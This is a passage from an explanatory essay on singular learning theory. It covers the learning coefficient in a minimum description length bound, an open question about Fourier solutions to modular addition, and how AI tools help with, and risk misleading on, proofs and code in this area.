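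In their example, each observation is one bit, and the probability of a 1 is (4 + w₁ + w₂)/16, with both parameters between 0 and 1. The program halves the sides of the cell once before the second observation and twice more before the third. By the hundredth observation, it has halved them 13 times. Only the sum w₁ + w₂ affects the predictions, so λ = 1/2 if the true sum lies strictly between 0 and 2. The complexity term is then ½ log n, although the model has two parameters.

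Troiani and Murfet use the geometry when they replace −log Zₙ with Watanabe's expansion. Without his theorem, they would still have a bound in terms of Zₙ, but λ would not appear in it. They relied more on the geometry's results than on its techniques, since they had to understand the theorem's conditions but did not need blow-ups to construct the program.

The result also does not settle the dispute with Skalse. It is an upper bound, so a much shorter description of the data may exist. The bound includes a constant for the length of the model's description, and in the w⁸ example this constant would have to include the description length of the entire lookup table. A complicated function can therefore still have a small λ.

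### Does the smallest coefficient force a Fourier solution?

Levine's problem about modular addition requires more geometry. Neural networks trained to add modulo p often learn an algorithm based on waves, which represents each number as an angle and adds the angles. Other weights can give the same answers using a different algorithm. Levine explains that this matters for safety because networks with equally low training loss can behave differently on unfamiliar inputs, depending on which algorithm they learned.

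The question is whether the smallest LLC forces exact solutions near a single-frequency one to take the same form. If so, a preference for a small LLC would favour a specific and interpretable mechanism. A theorem showing this would be a result about a neural network in particular, which is what Skalse found missing.

Sampling cannot prove such a statement, because it can examine only some of the solutions. It might not even find a counterexample reliably, because an extra direction in which the loss rises quadratically adds only 1/2 to the LLC, and a 2 per cent error in an estimate of 40 is 0.8.

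Part of a proof might need only linear algebra, because the bounds from the Hessian's rank and the solution set's codimension give the exact LLC wherever they agree. The bounds can disagree where families of solutions cross, for instance when all the weights of one neuron are zero. Those points need closer analysis and may have the smallest LLCs.

Other mathematics may answer related questions. Vaintrob cites a Bayesian analysis of modular addition that uses mean-field theory, which describes the distribution of neurons instead of tracking each one. Vaintrob reports that experiments confirmed the analysis's exact predictions. This is a reason to compare methods before spending months on a resolution of singularities.

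### Does AI lower the barrier?

AI systems now prove theorems and write research software, so a researcher no longer has to do every calculation by hand. Two papers discussed here disclose such help. Levine wrote his survey with AI collaborators. Ji and colleagues used generative AI for software, illustrations, running experiments, searching the literature and preparing the manuscript. Their study took a lot of engineering for three authors, since it covered 22,176 combinations of component and checkpoint. Neither disclosure describes an AI system resolving a singularity, or reports how much time the AI saved or what mistakes it made.

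Resolutions are a promising task for AI because they are much easier to check than to find. For the cusp, one substitution confirms the final powers. A computer algebra system can do the substitutions, but someone has to know that the check must also confirm that the charts cover every direction.

Even when a proof has been formally checked, someone still has to check that it proves the intended statement. Levine warns that an AI tool may produce a correct formal proof of something weaker than the mathematician intended. In the modular-addition problem, an AI might prove that Fourier solutions have the smallest LLC among all smooth points of the solution set. A proof checker would accept this, but the original question would remain open. A crossing can have a smaller LLC than every smooth point around it, as in the example of three lines through the origin. A researcher who did not know this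 could easily mistake the weaker theorem for a solution.

The same applies to code. The published advice on acceptance probabilities reverses the rule, so an AI system that implemented it would write a program that is wrong but runs without an error message. To catch this, the user has to know what the acceptance probability measures, or test the program on a model whose coefficient is known. AI can write that test too, but the user must supply the correct coefficient and make sure that it is λ and not 2λ.
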